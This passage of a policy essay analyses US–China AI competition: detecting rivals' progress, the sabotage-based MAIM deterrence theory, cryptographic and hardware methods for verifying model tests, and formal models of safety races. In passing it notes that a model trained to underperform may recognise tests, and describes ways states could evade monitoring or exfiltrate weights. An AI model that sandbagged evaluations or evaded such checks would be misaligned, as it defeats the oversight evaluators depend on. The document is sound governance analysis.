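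A mandatory test would lengthen the holding time. But if the law set a fixed waiting period for every frontier model, a rival could subtract that period from any delay, and only an unusually long wait would suggest anything about a particular model. Delays are harder to interpret under the present American arrangements. When OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6 in June at the administration's request, an observer in Beijing could not tell whether officials had found something alarming or were being cautious.

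Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that in August the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 but held back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls. The company cited the model's skill at finding and exploiting security flaws. Z.ai then published the weights, according to NIST. The US government could then test the company's claims on its own machines, which the Chinese government could never do with Mythos Preview. A delay is therefore much easier to interpret if the developer publishes the weights afterwards.

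### Data centres and spies

The largest data centres are too big to hide from satellites, and their power and cooling equipment gives a rough idea of how much computing they can support. Satellite images do not show whether the chips inside are training a new model, running experiments or answering customers' questions. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) gives an example in which American analysts see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is surging ahead, when China is preparing a nationwide cloud service.

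Important advances can also happen without new buildings. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that cost considerably less to develop than its American competitors, which its developers attributed partly to better algorithms. AI Frontiers cites reports that senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations were surprised, which suggests that American intelligence had given no useful warning. More recently, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 became better at hacking than its predecessor, GLM-5.2, without being a larger model. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) notes that Z.ai built it on the same 700-billion-parameter base as GLM-5.2, released two months earlier.

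Espionage could reveal what the other methods miss, including unreleased weights and the evidence Anthropic redacted. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) says that a single unknown flaw in the workplace messaging program Slack, or in the iPhone, would be enough to spy on most AI companies. According to AI Frontiers, China has the easier task because security at American laboratories is lax and the Chinese state can watch its own companies and citizens more closely. But leading Chinese companies publish many of their weights, which gives the United States a compensating advantage.

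Nobody outside the intelligence services knows how much spying has produced. The public record is therefore a minimum estimate of what Beijing or Washington knows. It leaves out unreleased models, the results of classified tests such as the cyber benchmark under Executive Order 14409, and most of the evidence on how fast AI is speeding up research. Mandatory testing would add to the classified results, so a rival would know that the American government had examined a model but not what it had found.

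### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's AI chief, propose a theory called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. They define superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They argue that a state that builds such a system would endanger its rivals' survival if it controls the system, and everyone's survival if it loses control. Rivals therefore have a strong reason to disable the project before it succeeds, and a state that expects this should not bid for dominance.

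They describe a ladder of possible attacks. A rival begins by spying. It may then turn to covert sabotage, such as recruiting an insider to tamper with training data or degrading a training run so that the finished model performs poorly. They cite Stuxnet, malware that damaged equipment in Iran's nuclear programme, as a precedent. The next steps are open cyberattacks on power or cooling, then missile strikes on data centres, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI.

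Hendrycks and colleagues think a defender could not easily escape. An underground data centre might take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one and push total spending to several hundred billion dollars, and hackers and disloyal staff could still get at it.

The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which each side could destroy the other even after being attacked. But nuclear deterrence relies on a threat to retaliate after a nuclear strike, which a government can hardly fail to notice. MAIM relies on a threat to stop a research project before it succeeds, so the threatening state has to recognise from outside that the project is close to success.

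Hendrycks and colleagues think this stand-off already exists. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney breaks their argument into three claims and assigns a personal probability to each. The first is that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (70 percent). The second is that, if so, China will act and delay American AI development by at least six months (60 percent). The third is that the United States will then back down instead of risking a world war (60 percent). Delaney treats the claims as largely independent and multiplies the probabilities to get about a 25 percent chance that all three hold.

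These are one analyst's judgments, but they show where the theory could fail even if a rival saw everything. One of the paper's own historical examples bears on the second claim. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It did not attack, and China tested a bomb in 1964.

### A missed advance or a false alarm

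AI Frontiers identifies two mistakes that a state relying on MAIM could make. The state could miss a real advance and do nothing while its rival became dominant, or it could misread ordinary activity as a bid for dominance, attack and provoke retaliation. Trying to avoid one mistake tends to make the other more likely.

The fear of missing an advance can strongly favour attack. Suppose sabotage would bring a state harm *C* through retaliation and lost trust, whether or not its fears were justified, and a rival's success would bring it harm *L*. If *p* is the chance both that the rival is about to succeed and that sabotage would prevent this, waiting brings an average harm of *pL*, so attacking looks better whenever *p* is greater than *C*/*L*.

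If *L* is ten times *C*, the threshold is 10 percent, so a government that put the chance at 15 percent would attack. If its estimates were accurate on average, 85 of every 100 such attacks would hit a project that was not about to succeed. The calculation leaves out the option of waiting for better evidence, which would usually be wiser. But a state that thinks the breakthrough could come within weeks may feel that it cannot wait. Each side may also fear that the other is making the same calculation, and AI Frontiers warns that this could push both towards striking first.

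The amount of warning a rival state would get depends on how fast AI progresses. AI Frontiers takes seriously the possibility of a takeoff lasting days or even minutes, too fast for any intelligence service to react. Delaney expects a sharp acceleration to take months to years, long enough for China to notice. METR's findings at Anthropic fit Delaney's view better, since the acceleration built up over about a year and was visible in benchmark scores. However, they come from a single company, and a gradual start does not rule out a later jump.

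AI Frontiers counts at least a dozen American laboratories working on frontier models, some with several sites, and monitoring them all would stretch any intelligence service. Delaney, by contrast, points out that the computing power is very centralised and relatively easy to sabotage. If both are right, a rival would find it easier to sabotage the right site than to know whether it should.

Rival states also have no clear line between a dangerous project and an acceptable one. Delaney notes that the leading state could gradually add computing power and enlarge its training runs, so that no single step seemed to justify an attack. One answer is that vague threats can still deter. Russia does not know exactly what would make NATO shoot down one of its aircraft, but it would probably be bolder if it knew that NATO would never do so. Small early attacks could also show where the line was before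 a larger conflict began.

Even if mandatory tests set clearer lines, such as a threshold for AI that automates AI research, a rival state would struggle to tell whether a model had crossed them. Anthropic's August report shows that even METR, with far more access than any rival, could not say for certain whether the models had crossed the early-warning threshold.

In the original MAIM paper, Hendrycks and colleagues offer a partial answer to the problem of observability. They argue that the threat of sabotage gives a state leverage to demand inspections, so it need not rely on spying alone. They also suggest that AI systems could one day inspect a rival's project and report only whether it complied. AI Frontiers objects that such inspectors do not exist and might not arrive until the dangerous thresholds have passed. For weaknesses beyond observability, AI Frontiers recommends a RAND critique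 by Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr. Hendrycks and Khoja later answered the critics, and Delaney collected the arguments, drawing on both sides.

Delaney mentions a cruder remedy, in which supporters of MAIM would stop short of the highest level of cybersecurity so that rivals can see into each other's projects. This would make surprise less likely. But an intruder who can look at a model's weights can usually copy them too, so the remedy conflicts with rules, such as the EU's, that require developers to protect their most capable models from theft.

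## Can a state prove its test results without giving away the model?

A state can prove some facts about a test without handing over the model. In November 2026 researchers reported that outsiders had tested a private Google model without seeing its weights or showing Google the questions. Beyond what that pilot offered, two rival governments would have to trust the chips, agree on what makes a test thorough, and find out whether a stronger model exists somewhere else, which testing cannot show.

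### The transparency-security trade-off

Arms races cost both sides money that they could save by agreeing to stop. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that states rarely agree because inspectors learn about more than compliance. They consider the usual explanation, that each side fears the other will cheat, incomplete because a state could remove that fear by letting inspectors in. But someone who checks a military base for banned weapons also learns how to attack it. An agreement has to reveal enough to expose cheating without giving the inspecting side a dangerous advantage. When this transparency-security trade-off is severe, no level of inspection satisfies both sides.

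In their model, one state might arm in secret and the other rewards it for not doing so. Leaving out the discount on future gains, a deal without inspections can hold if:

[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ λ(*W* − *V*) − *k*

Here λ is the chance that a round of secret arming succeeds, and τ is the chance that the rival's own intelligence services detect a round that has not succeeded. *S* is what the two sides together save by avoiding an arms race or a war. *W* − *V* is how much better off the cheater is with the new weapon than if caught without it, and *k* is the cost of a round of arming.

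In a hypothetical example, a round of arming costs 1 and succeeds 10 percent of the time, and the deal saves 10. When the weapon is worth 50 to the cheater, the deal can hold if the rival detects at least a third of attempts. When it is worth 90, the rival must detect 78 percent. When it is worth 120, the deal cannot hold even if the rival detects every attempt. A rival will therefore want to inspect more closely when a secret lead in AI seems more valuable.

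The model also assumes that everyone learns at once when secret arming succeeds. This assumption fits AI poorly, because a company can use a new AI system internally for months. A cheater that could hide its success would keep collecting the reward for good behaviour, so its rival would need better monitoring than the formula implies.

Coe and Vaynman tested the idea on historical cases. Iraq dismantled its banned weapons programmes after the 1991 Gulf War but kept obstructing inspectors. The office that had hidden the weapons also protected Saddam Hussein, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials mostly took the obstruction as evidence that Iraq still had weapons. A government that refused to let a rival test its AI models could be misread in the same way.

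Between the world wars, Britain's Admiralty opposed inspections for a different reason. They would have revealed how low its stocks of war material had fallen, which the First Lord called the "bareness of the cupboard", and France might then have doubted Britain's promise to defend it.

States can sometimes verify compliance without exposing secrets. In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections to verify a ban on intermediate-range missiles, then realised that it could not accept them on its own territory. The treaty it signed with the Soviet Union in 1987 relied on narrower inspections. At one missile factory, a sensor showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the technical details of the permitted ones.

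*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines 24 military technologies to find out when states can prove compliance without giving away secrets. It considers how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses, and how closely a technology is integrated with the rest of the armed forces and the economy. Military and civilian uses of nuclear technology are hard to tell apart, since the same plant can enrich uranium for power stations or bombs. But nuclear technology has few uses, so inspectors at a nuclear plant learn little about a country's other forces, and many states have accepted inspections.

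The military and civilian uses of drones, cyber weapons and space systems are hard to tell apart, and these technologies are closely integrated into both sectors. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination the "dead zone", because checking compliance requires deep access that would expose many other secrets. Agreements on such technologies have almost always failed. Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone too, and suggest that states should regulate how others use these technologies instead of who has them.

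In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) disagree with Vaynman and Volpe about superintelligence. They argue that states could verify a ban on it, because a project to build it would look very different from civilian AI and have few ties to the rest of the economy. This may be true of a dedicated government project, but companies built the strongest models of 2026 and sell them to ordinary customers, so Vaynman and Volpe's description fits present-day AI better. However, Vaynman and Volpe are pessimistic mainly about inspecting whole AI systems, and a test result can disclose much less.

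### What a test result gives away

Detailed test results can expose a model's capabilities and weaknesses. If a government shows that its model can break into a certain kind of network, a rival learns which defences to repair and how far behind it is. The results might also reveal a prompt that defeats the model's safeguards, or a low score that the rival could take as a reason to press its advantage. A full record of a successful hacking test also contains a method of attack, and the testers' methods for drawing out the ability could help a rival improve its own models.

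The test may be secret too. Questions about nuclear or biological weapons reveal what the testers know, and a developer that sees the questions beforehand can train its model to pass.

Releasing only a pass or a fail reveals less about the model, but a rival that could choose a new threshold for each test would soon learn the score. Seven yes-or-no answers can identify any whole number from 0 to 100, because they can distinguish 128 possibilities. To prevent this, the two sides would have to fix the thresholds and the number of tests in advance.

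Even if a state reports only that a model passed, it is making four claims that each need different evidence: the model that passed is the one in use, the test took place, the test was thorough, and nobody is hiding a stronger model.

### Matching the tested model to the one in use

A developer can identify a model without revealing it by making a cryptographic commitment. The developer runs the file of weights through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. Nobody can work out the weights from the string, and changing a single weight produces a different string. The developer gives the string to the rival before the test. The test computer then calculates the string for the weights it has loaded, and the two strings must match. Computers that run the model for customers or staff can report their strings in the same way.

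Requiring the released model to match the tested one exactly is often too strict, because even a harmless correction would break the match. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, note that developers often modify a model between outside testing and release. They suggest keeping a secure record of every change, which would let a rival confirm that the released model differs only slightly from the tested one. But even a little retraining can remove a model's safeguards, so the agreement would need a rule for when a change requires a new test.

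A rival must also be sure that a computer is running the reported model. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a check that takes relatively little computation. It relies on the finding that two models with sufficiently different outputs also differ in their internal patterns of activity. A client can therefore detect whether a provider has substituted a model that behaves very differently. The method is weaker against a provider that cheats in other ways, and it does not verify how the model was trained.

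If a model is sold to the public, the rival can buy access and repeat some of the tests. This does not work for a model that a company uses only internally.

### Showing that the test took place

A secure enclave is an area of a computer whose contents are meant to be hidden even from the computer's owner. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip, and the chip uses them to sign statements that outsiders can check. While the enclave runs, it encrypts everything in its memory.

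Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, explain how two parties can use one to run a test:

1. The enclave starts, calculates a hash of each layer of its software, and signs a report listing them.
2. Each party checks the signature and compares the hashes with those of the software it agreed to. The report includes a fresh number that the party has just supplied, so nobody can reuse an old report.
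3. The developer sends in the encrypted weights and the evaluator sends in the encrypted questions.
4. Both approve the programs, the enclave runs the test, and only the agreed result comes out.

The evaluator can thus know, without seeing the model, that the agreed test ran on the agreed model. In the Google pilot, staff of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with questions about weapons, cyberattacks and other dangers, drawn from a reserve that no model had ever processed. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a separate test with its own private questions. This was real progress from a 2024 trial of an earlier version, which had used GPT-2, a small and old model, and just five questions. Encryption reduced computing speed by less than 5 percent.

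The pilot still required a good deal of trust in Google. AVERI accepted some of the company's private code without being able to check it, because replacing all of that code with software AVERI could inspect would have taken too much engineering. Google's own service verified the enclave's report. The model also ran on a single Nvidia H100 chip, while the largest models need many connected chips.

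Trask and colleagues say the guarantees hold only if the cloud company and the chip maker do not collude against the user. A British evaluator might trust Google, Intel and Nvidia not to do so. A Chinese evaluator would have to assume that the American government could pressure all three, and an American evaluator would have the same concern about a Chinese model running on Huawei chips. Scher and Thiergart add that Nvidia's protection was not designed to withstand advanced physical attacks, which a state would have plenty of time to carry out on a machine in its own territory.

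### Showing that the test was thorough

An enclave can prove that the agreed program ran, but the program may have been an easy test. Good elicitation requires testers to decide what to try next as they learn more, which is hard to write into a program both governments have approved in advance.

A jointly built test facility would allow more freedom. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that the rival states build, maintain and guard together. A developer's ordinary data centre would record commitments to the models and data it used. The developer would later send the encrypted originals to the neutral centre, which would check them against the commitments, run the rival's secret tests and release only the results.

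The host state would then worry that a program meant to measure hacking skill could instead copy part of the model and hide it in the digits of a long score. Harack and colleagues therefore recommend research on "meta-evaluations", which check that a secret test does what its owner claims. Open standards would make it harder to present a fake test as a real one, but easier for developers to train models to pass the real tests.

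The inspecting state has to worry that a model might deliberately underperform on tests. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) points out that keeping the questions secret makes it harder for a developer to train its model to fail them. But a model trained to underperform may only need to recognise that it is being tested. Scher and Thiergart think it may be impossible to prove that testers have drawn out the full ability of a sufficiently advanced AI.

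Human inspectors could notice tricks that a fixed program would miss, but they could also remember secrets and pass them on. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors might live on site with limited contact with their home country. Their more ambitious idea is an "evaluations bot" that both states would build and trust, similar to the AI inspectors that Hendrycks and colleagues hope for. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart guessed that this kind of work was one to four years away. AI agents have become far more capable since then, but each state would still have to convince itself that the other had not tampered with the bot.

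### Why testing cannot rule out a hidden model

A test provides evidence only about the model that a state submits. A government could submit its second-best model and cooperate fully while running a stronger one in another building. The commitment would match, the enclave would work and the inspectors would be satisfied. Further testing of the submitted model would not reveal the stronger one. Harack and colleagues describe the general difficulty that a state can prove it has a capability by demonstrating it, but has no similar way to prove that it lacks one.

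The evidence has to come from the resources needed to build a model. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into accounting for the chips in known data centres and searching for unknown ones.

In known data centres, the owner can declare what each chip did, and inspectors can repeat a sample of the work in a trusted facility. They then add up the verified work and compare it with the chips' total capacity. Suppose a country declares how it used 100,000 chips over 90 days, a total of 216 million chip-hours. If inspectors can account for 95 percent, the remaining 10.8 million could run 5,000 chips for the whole period. Baker and colleagues define large-scale use as thousands of chips for several months, so a 5 percent gap could hide the kind of project they want to detect.

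Even honest records can be hard to reconcile. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a training run declared at 10²⁵ operations that takes 1.5 times as many because the chips repeat some calculations to save memory. Inspectors have to decide whether the difference is normal or conceals other work.

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose making the records harder to fake by putting a device on every cable into and out of a data centre to record a hash of everything that passes. The inspector would see only the hashes, but could later pick some at random and require the owner to produce the matching data for analysis in a secure facility. If a share *p* of the records is false, *k* random checks catch at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With 3,200 checks, inspectors would have a 96 percent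 chance of catching an owner who had falsified one record in a thousand, however much traffic there was.

The design uses optical splitters to let each side watch what the other's equipment sends, so they don't need to share a processor that both trust. It does not directly stop secret work inside the data centre, but it makes the results hard to get out. It also requires physical guards to make sure there is no other cable or transmitter.

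None of this covers a data centre that inspectors do not know about. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) relies on a single study suggesting that outsiders can detect a facility with computing power equal to 10,000 H100 chips, and acknowledges that it did not look closely at deliberate concealment. Tracking chips from the factory may work better than searching for buildings, because few companies make the chips. But military chips are a particular problem, since an adversary could use a list of their locations to choose targets.

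Small research projects are harder still to find. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites an estimate that developers produced about half of the innovations behind two leading models with less computing power than eight H100s. He considers a cluster that small effectively undetectable. Testing whether an idea works at full scale takes much more computing power, so a hidden project would probably be easier to find as it got closer to producing a frontier model. It would be harder to find if the state only had to retrain a strong model it already had.

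People may be the best source of evidence about hidden projects. Scher lists whistleblowers, interviews with researchers, and international search warrants. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets its members request a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, although none has used this right. To encourage whistleblowers, Scher suggests asylum for their families and cash rewards like those of the US financial regulator, which has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. These methods will become less useful if AI systems take over most of the research, because fewer people will know what a project is doing.

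Scher also lists an indirect use for testing, to look for gains in ability that a company's declared research does not explain. A sudden jump might suggest hidden work, but the declared models would show no such jump if a state kept its secret model separate from them.

### What is ready

Proposals for checking compliance with AI agreements range from methods governments already use to hardware nobody has built. The estimates in this table assume that governments cooperate, and most come from researchers who want verification to succeed.

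| Method | What it could help to show | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblowers and interviews | That no stronger model is hidden | Usable now | Staff may stay loyal or lie |
| Visiting inspectors | That a test took place and was thorough; how many chips a site holds | Usable now if the host agrees | Inspectors may learn secrets |
| Enclaves on existing chips | That the agreed test ran on the model in use | Trask and colleagues tested one on a single chip; Scher and Thiergart estimated 1–4 years for matching tested and deployed models | A state may be able to break into the hardware |
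| Devices on network cables | That declared computing records are accurate | Cankaya and colleagues expect a small team to need a few months for a demonstration device | Hidden sites |
| Neutral data centre | That a secret test was thorough | Harack and colleagues expect a few years | Both states must trust the building and everything in it |
| New security features in AI chips | Most claims about declared computing | Several years to design, make and install | Nobody can check a finished advanced chip completely without destroying it |

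Harack and colleagues conclude that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today, but could after five years of serious effort. Baker and colleagues think a determined state could probably get around the technical methods until much more research is done, though they found a plausible solution to every problem they identified.

One proposal combines six kinds of evidence: security features in chips, network devices, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews, and national intelligence. If four methods each had a 50 percent chance of catching a violation, and their failures were independent, together they would have a 94 percent chance of catching it. In practice the failures would probably be related, because a state planning to cheat would prepare for all four.

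Developers now replace their models within months, so if a neutral data centre took several years to open, the models and tests it was designed for would be long out of date. The building and its security procedures would still be useful only if they could handle much larger models and tests that take weeks.

### National institutes testing together

Governments of mostly friendly countries have already tried joint testing. AISI lists ten members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. China is not a member.

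The network held its first joint exercise in November 2024. The second examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The third, in July 2025, tested agents for data leaks, fraud and cybersecurity. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025) says the EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests.

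These exercises help institutes agree on what a thorough test looks like, which a treaty would also require, but they were not designed to catch a cheating government. Neither China nor the United States is named as a participant in the second or third exercise. The United States has remained active in the network, however. CAISI hosted the network's members in San Diego in December 2025 to discuss automated evaluations, and said afterwards that it would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network.

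China has been building a separate organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organisation. Twenty-nine countries founded it in Shanghai in July 2026, and nine more had joined by mid-August, according to ChinaTechNews' *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (2026). The article also reports that Washington was drafting a letter telling 35 countries that they could not belong to both camps. Such a split would make it harder to agree on a shared testing method.

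American and Chinese institutes could most easily begin with a model whose weights are already public. Both could download it, run the same tests on their own computers and compare scores. Neither would give away a model, and any difference in scores would show where their methods differed. They would still have to share some test questions, so mathematics or ordinary programming would be a safer starting point than hacking.

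### Two precedents from the Cold War

The United States and the Soviet Union solved a similar problem for nuclear tests. Their Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, but American officials suspected the Soviets of exceeding the limit. Estimates of an explosion's yield from distant earthquake sensors depended on the rock at the test site, so the two sides could keep disputing them.

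In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union each measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site. Soviet scientists brought instruments to Nevada in August, and American scientists brought theirs to Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, in September. The Americans preferred to estimate the yield by measuring how fast the shock wave crushed a cable in a hole near the bomb. Instruments that close could have picked up clues about the bomb's design, so the two governments had to agree on what the visitors could record. In 1990 they added a protocol to the 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty allowing on-site measurement of larger tests, and the treaty finally took effect.

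The experiment was valuable partly because it let the two sides try out their methods before relying on them. In an AI equivalent, each country would let the other's inspectors test one older model whose secrets no longer mattered much. Both countries would learn whether the equipment worked and how much it revealed.

The START treaty of 1991 went further by requiring the exchange of telemetry, the measurements that a missile sends by radio during a test flight. Article X prohibited the two countries from encrypting or jamming these signals, with limited exceptions. After a flight, the testing country also had to hand over recordings and the information needed to interpret them. The other country's analysts could then work out for themselves how much weight the missile could carry, which the treaty limited. New START, signed in 2010, kept a reduced exchange covering at most five launches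 a year for each side.

Sharing raw missile telemetry let each side do its own analysis instead of trusting the other's conclusions. AI testers could exchange full transcripts for the same reason, but these would give away more, because a rival could use a model's detailed answers to train its own model, whereas telemetry describes a missile without providing the means to build one.

The nuclear examples also relied on physical measurement. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that trained experts could check such readings against objective standards, and that there is no comparable way to detect harmful AI behaviour before it happens. A 200-kiloton explosion breaks a 150-kiloton limit regardless of intent, but a model's score depends on how hard the testers tried and perhaps on whether the model recognised the test.

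Large nuclear explosions and missile flights were difficult to hide, and a country that wanted reliable long-range missiles had to flight-test them. But a company can train and use a model without doing anything outsiders would notice.

Explosions and missile tests are the closest comparison, but an AI model is much easier to change after its test. A measured explosion cannot change, and turning a tested missile into a substantially different one takes years and usually more flights. A developer can copy a tested model within hours, keep the original for the inspectors and retrain the copy. Keeping a verified result valid therefore requires continuing checks on where the weights are and what the developer does to them, as well as a new test after each important change.

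## Does knowing a rival's capabilities make a race safer?

Formal models suggest that sharing test results both rivals believed would make their race safer if the results showed a wide gap in capabilities, but more dangerous if the gap was narrow and a small lead was worth a great deal. The models assume that states act rationally under stated conditions, and nobody has checked them against governments racing to build AI. They also focus on accidents, in which a state that hurries releases something dangerous, and mostly leave out preventive attack.

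### When caution costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race among several teams to build the first AI powerful enough to transform the world. Each team receives a random capability *c* between 0 and a maximum µ, then chooses a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, wins, so every precaution slows a team down. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

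A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. If *e* is 0, the team does not mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster.

The danger of a race depends on what the teams know about each other's capabilities. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks if it is weak, because it would probably lose otherwise. If everyone's capability is public, the leader takes risks when a rival is close, however strong they both are.

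In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, two teams with an enmity of 1 and capabilities between 0 and 2 have zero chance of disaster if neither knows any capability, even its own. The chance is 33 percent if each team knows only its own capability, and 42 percent if both capabilities are public. With an enmity of 0.5 and capabilities between 0 and 0.5, so that skipping precautions matters more than skill, the chances are 50, 78 and 67 percent. Ignorance is safest in both examples. Compared with each team knowing only its own capability, making both public raises the danger in the first example and lowers it in the second.

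In this model, mandatory testing could make the race more dangerous even if the results stayed secret, because a test tells a state how strong its own AI systems are. The 2013 paper described complete ignorance as close to reality, because research teams knew their resources but not how hard AI would be to build. Developers now measure their systems constantly, so a mandatory test would add little to what they know, though it might tell their governments a good deal. The more useful comparison today is between capabilities that each side keeps private and capabilities that both sides can see.

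### Adding luck to the race

In Armstrong's model the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allow for luck. They have two states, *i* and *j*, with capabilities *x*ᵢ and *x*ⱼ, each equally likely to be anything from 0 to µ. Each state chooses a safety level *s*, and its performance is *k* = *x* − *s*. State *i* then wins with probability:

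e^(*mk*ᵢ) / [e^(*mk*ᵢ) + e^(*mk*ⱼ)]

Decisiveness (*m*) measures how much a small lead raises the chance of winning. A state with a performance lead of 0.1 wins 52 percent of the time if *m* is 1, 73 percent if *m* is 10, and 99 percent if *m* is 50.

Only the winner puts the technology to use, and a disaster hurts both states equally. The payoffs are the same as in Armstrong's model, with enmity written as η. State *i* therefore chooses *s*ᵢ to maximise:

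*s*ᵢ × (chance that *i* wins) + (1 − η) × *s*ⱼ × (chance that *j* wins)

Emery-Xu and colleagues model a race between two states under unknown, private and public information about capabilities. When capabilities are unknown, both states choose the same safety level, and the race is always at least as safe as when each state knows only its own capabilities. In that private case, a state takes more precautions the stronger it is. When capabilities are public, both states base their precautions on the gap between them.

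Public information is safer than private information unless decisiveness is high. In a simulation with an enmity of 0.9 and capabilities up to 1.44, private information becomes safer when decisiveness, *m*, reaches 6. At that level, a performance lead of 0.1 gives a 65 percent chance of winning, so even "high" decisiveness does not make the leader nearly certain to win.

Luck has a large effect on safety when both states know that they are exactly level. The model then gives a safety level of 2/(*m*η), up to a maximum of 1. With an enmity (η) of 0.8, each state takes a quarter of the possible precautions when *m* is 10, half when it is 5 and all of them when it is 2.5. When *m* is low, winning is largely a matter of luck, so cutting corners gains too little to justify the risk. If each state knows only its own capability, safety improves more slowly as decisiveness falls, because the danger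 comes mainly from weak states that assume they are behind.

### A wide gap and a narrow gap

For simplicity, suppose decisiveness is so high that any lead wins, the leader's capability is 1.2, and enmity (η) is 0.8. If capabilities are private, the leader's best safety level is its capability divided by 1 + η, or 1.2/1.8, which is about 0.67. The chance of disaster is then 33 percent whether the rival is close or far behind, because the leader cannot tell how close the rival is.

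If the two states publish their capabilities, the leader must consider whether its rival would gain by overtaking. Suppose the leader chooses safety level *s*. A rival that accepts defeat gets 0.2*s*, since it values the leader's success at 0.2. To overtake, the rival must cut its own safety to just below *s* minus the gap, and winning is then worth about *s* minus the gap. The rival gains by overtaking only if this is more than 0.2*s*, or equivalently if 0.8*s* is more than the gap. The leader can therefore raise its safety level as far as the gap divided by 0.8 without giving the rival a reason to overtake.

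| | Rival far behind (capability 0.4) | Rival close behind (capability 1.0) |
|---|---|---|
| Gap | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Chance of disaster, private capabilities | 33% | 33% |
| Leader's safety level, public capabilities | 1 | 0.25 |
| Chance of disaster, public capabilities | 0% | 75% |

When the results are disclosed, the leader with the wide gap learns that its lead is large enough to let it take every precaution. The leader with the narrow gap learns that its lead is too small to allow many, and cuts its safety level from 0.67 to 0.25. In this example, publishing the results makes the race safer if the rival's capability is below about 0.67 and more dangerous if it is above that.

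A state that could choose whether to publish would first want to know the gap between its capabilities and its rival's. The model leaves out this choice because it takes as given what each side knows. In practice, a government's refusal to publish might be a sign that the race was close.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their results with Cold War cases. In 1957 Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States rushed to build long-range missiles. In 1961 the Americans learned that they had 40 such missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that reliable information might have prevented the race.

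The rest of the story fits the model less well. By 1965 the United States had more than 1,000 of these missiles, and it built nearly all of them after learning that it was far ahead. The model is about safety, not the number of weapons, but a state that calms down when it sees a wide lead would be unlikely to build so many.

The space race is the paper's example of a narrow gap made public. Before the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, President Eisenhower had given the American satellite programme low priority. After the launch, the United States hurried and put its own satellite in orbit within four months. Disclosure sped up a close race in this case, but satellites were far less dangerous to the rest of the world than the technologies the model is meant to describe.

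Decisiveness can also change during a race. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for an atomic bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on nuclear fission. By 1942 the American and British governments were much surer of how to build a bomb, and the work had become secret and urgent. In the model, decisiveness is fixed and both sides know it, so the model cannot describe this change, or a race in which one side thinks a small lead is decisive and the other does not.

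An extension of the model lets the losing state cause a disaster too, for example by running its own dangerous test before the race ends. Both states then take fewer precautions, because some of the benefit of each state's caution goes to its rival. The extension fits AI better than the basic version, since American and Chinese companies both release powerful AI systems and either could have a serious accident.

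### When the laggard gambles

A state that is behind can also wait until it understands the technology better. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022, preliminary draft) builds a model around this option. Two states each have one of three levels of knowledge, and each can see the other's level. In every round a state decides whether to deploy the technology and how powerful a version to use, and then it may move up a level by chance. The most powerful version it can build is the most likely to win but also the most likely to cause a disaster. At the top level of knowledge, it can deploy without risk. Both states would rather lose the race than suffer a disaster.

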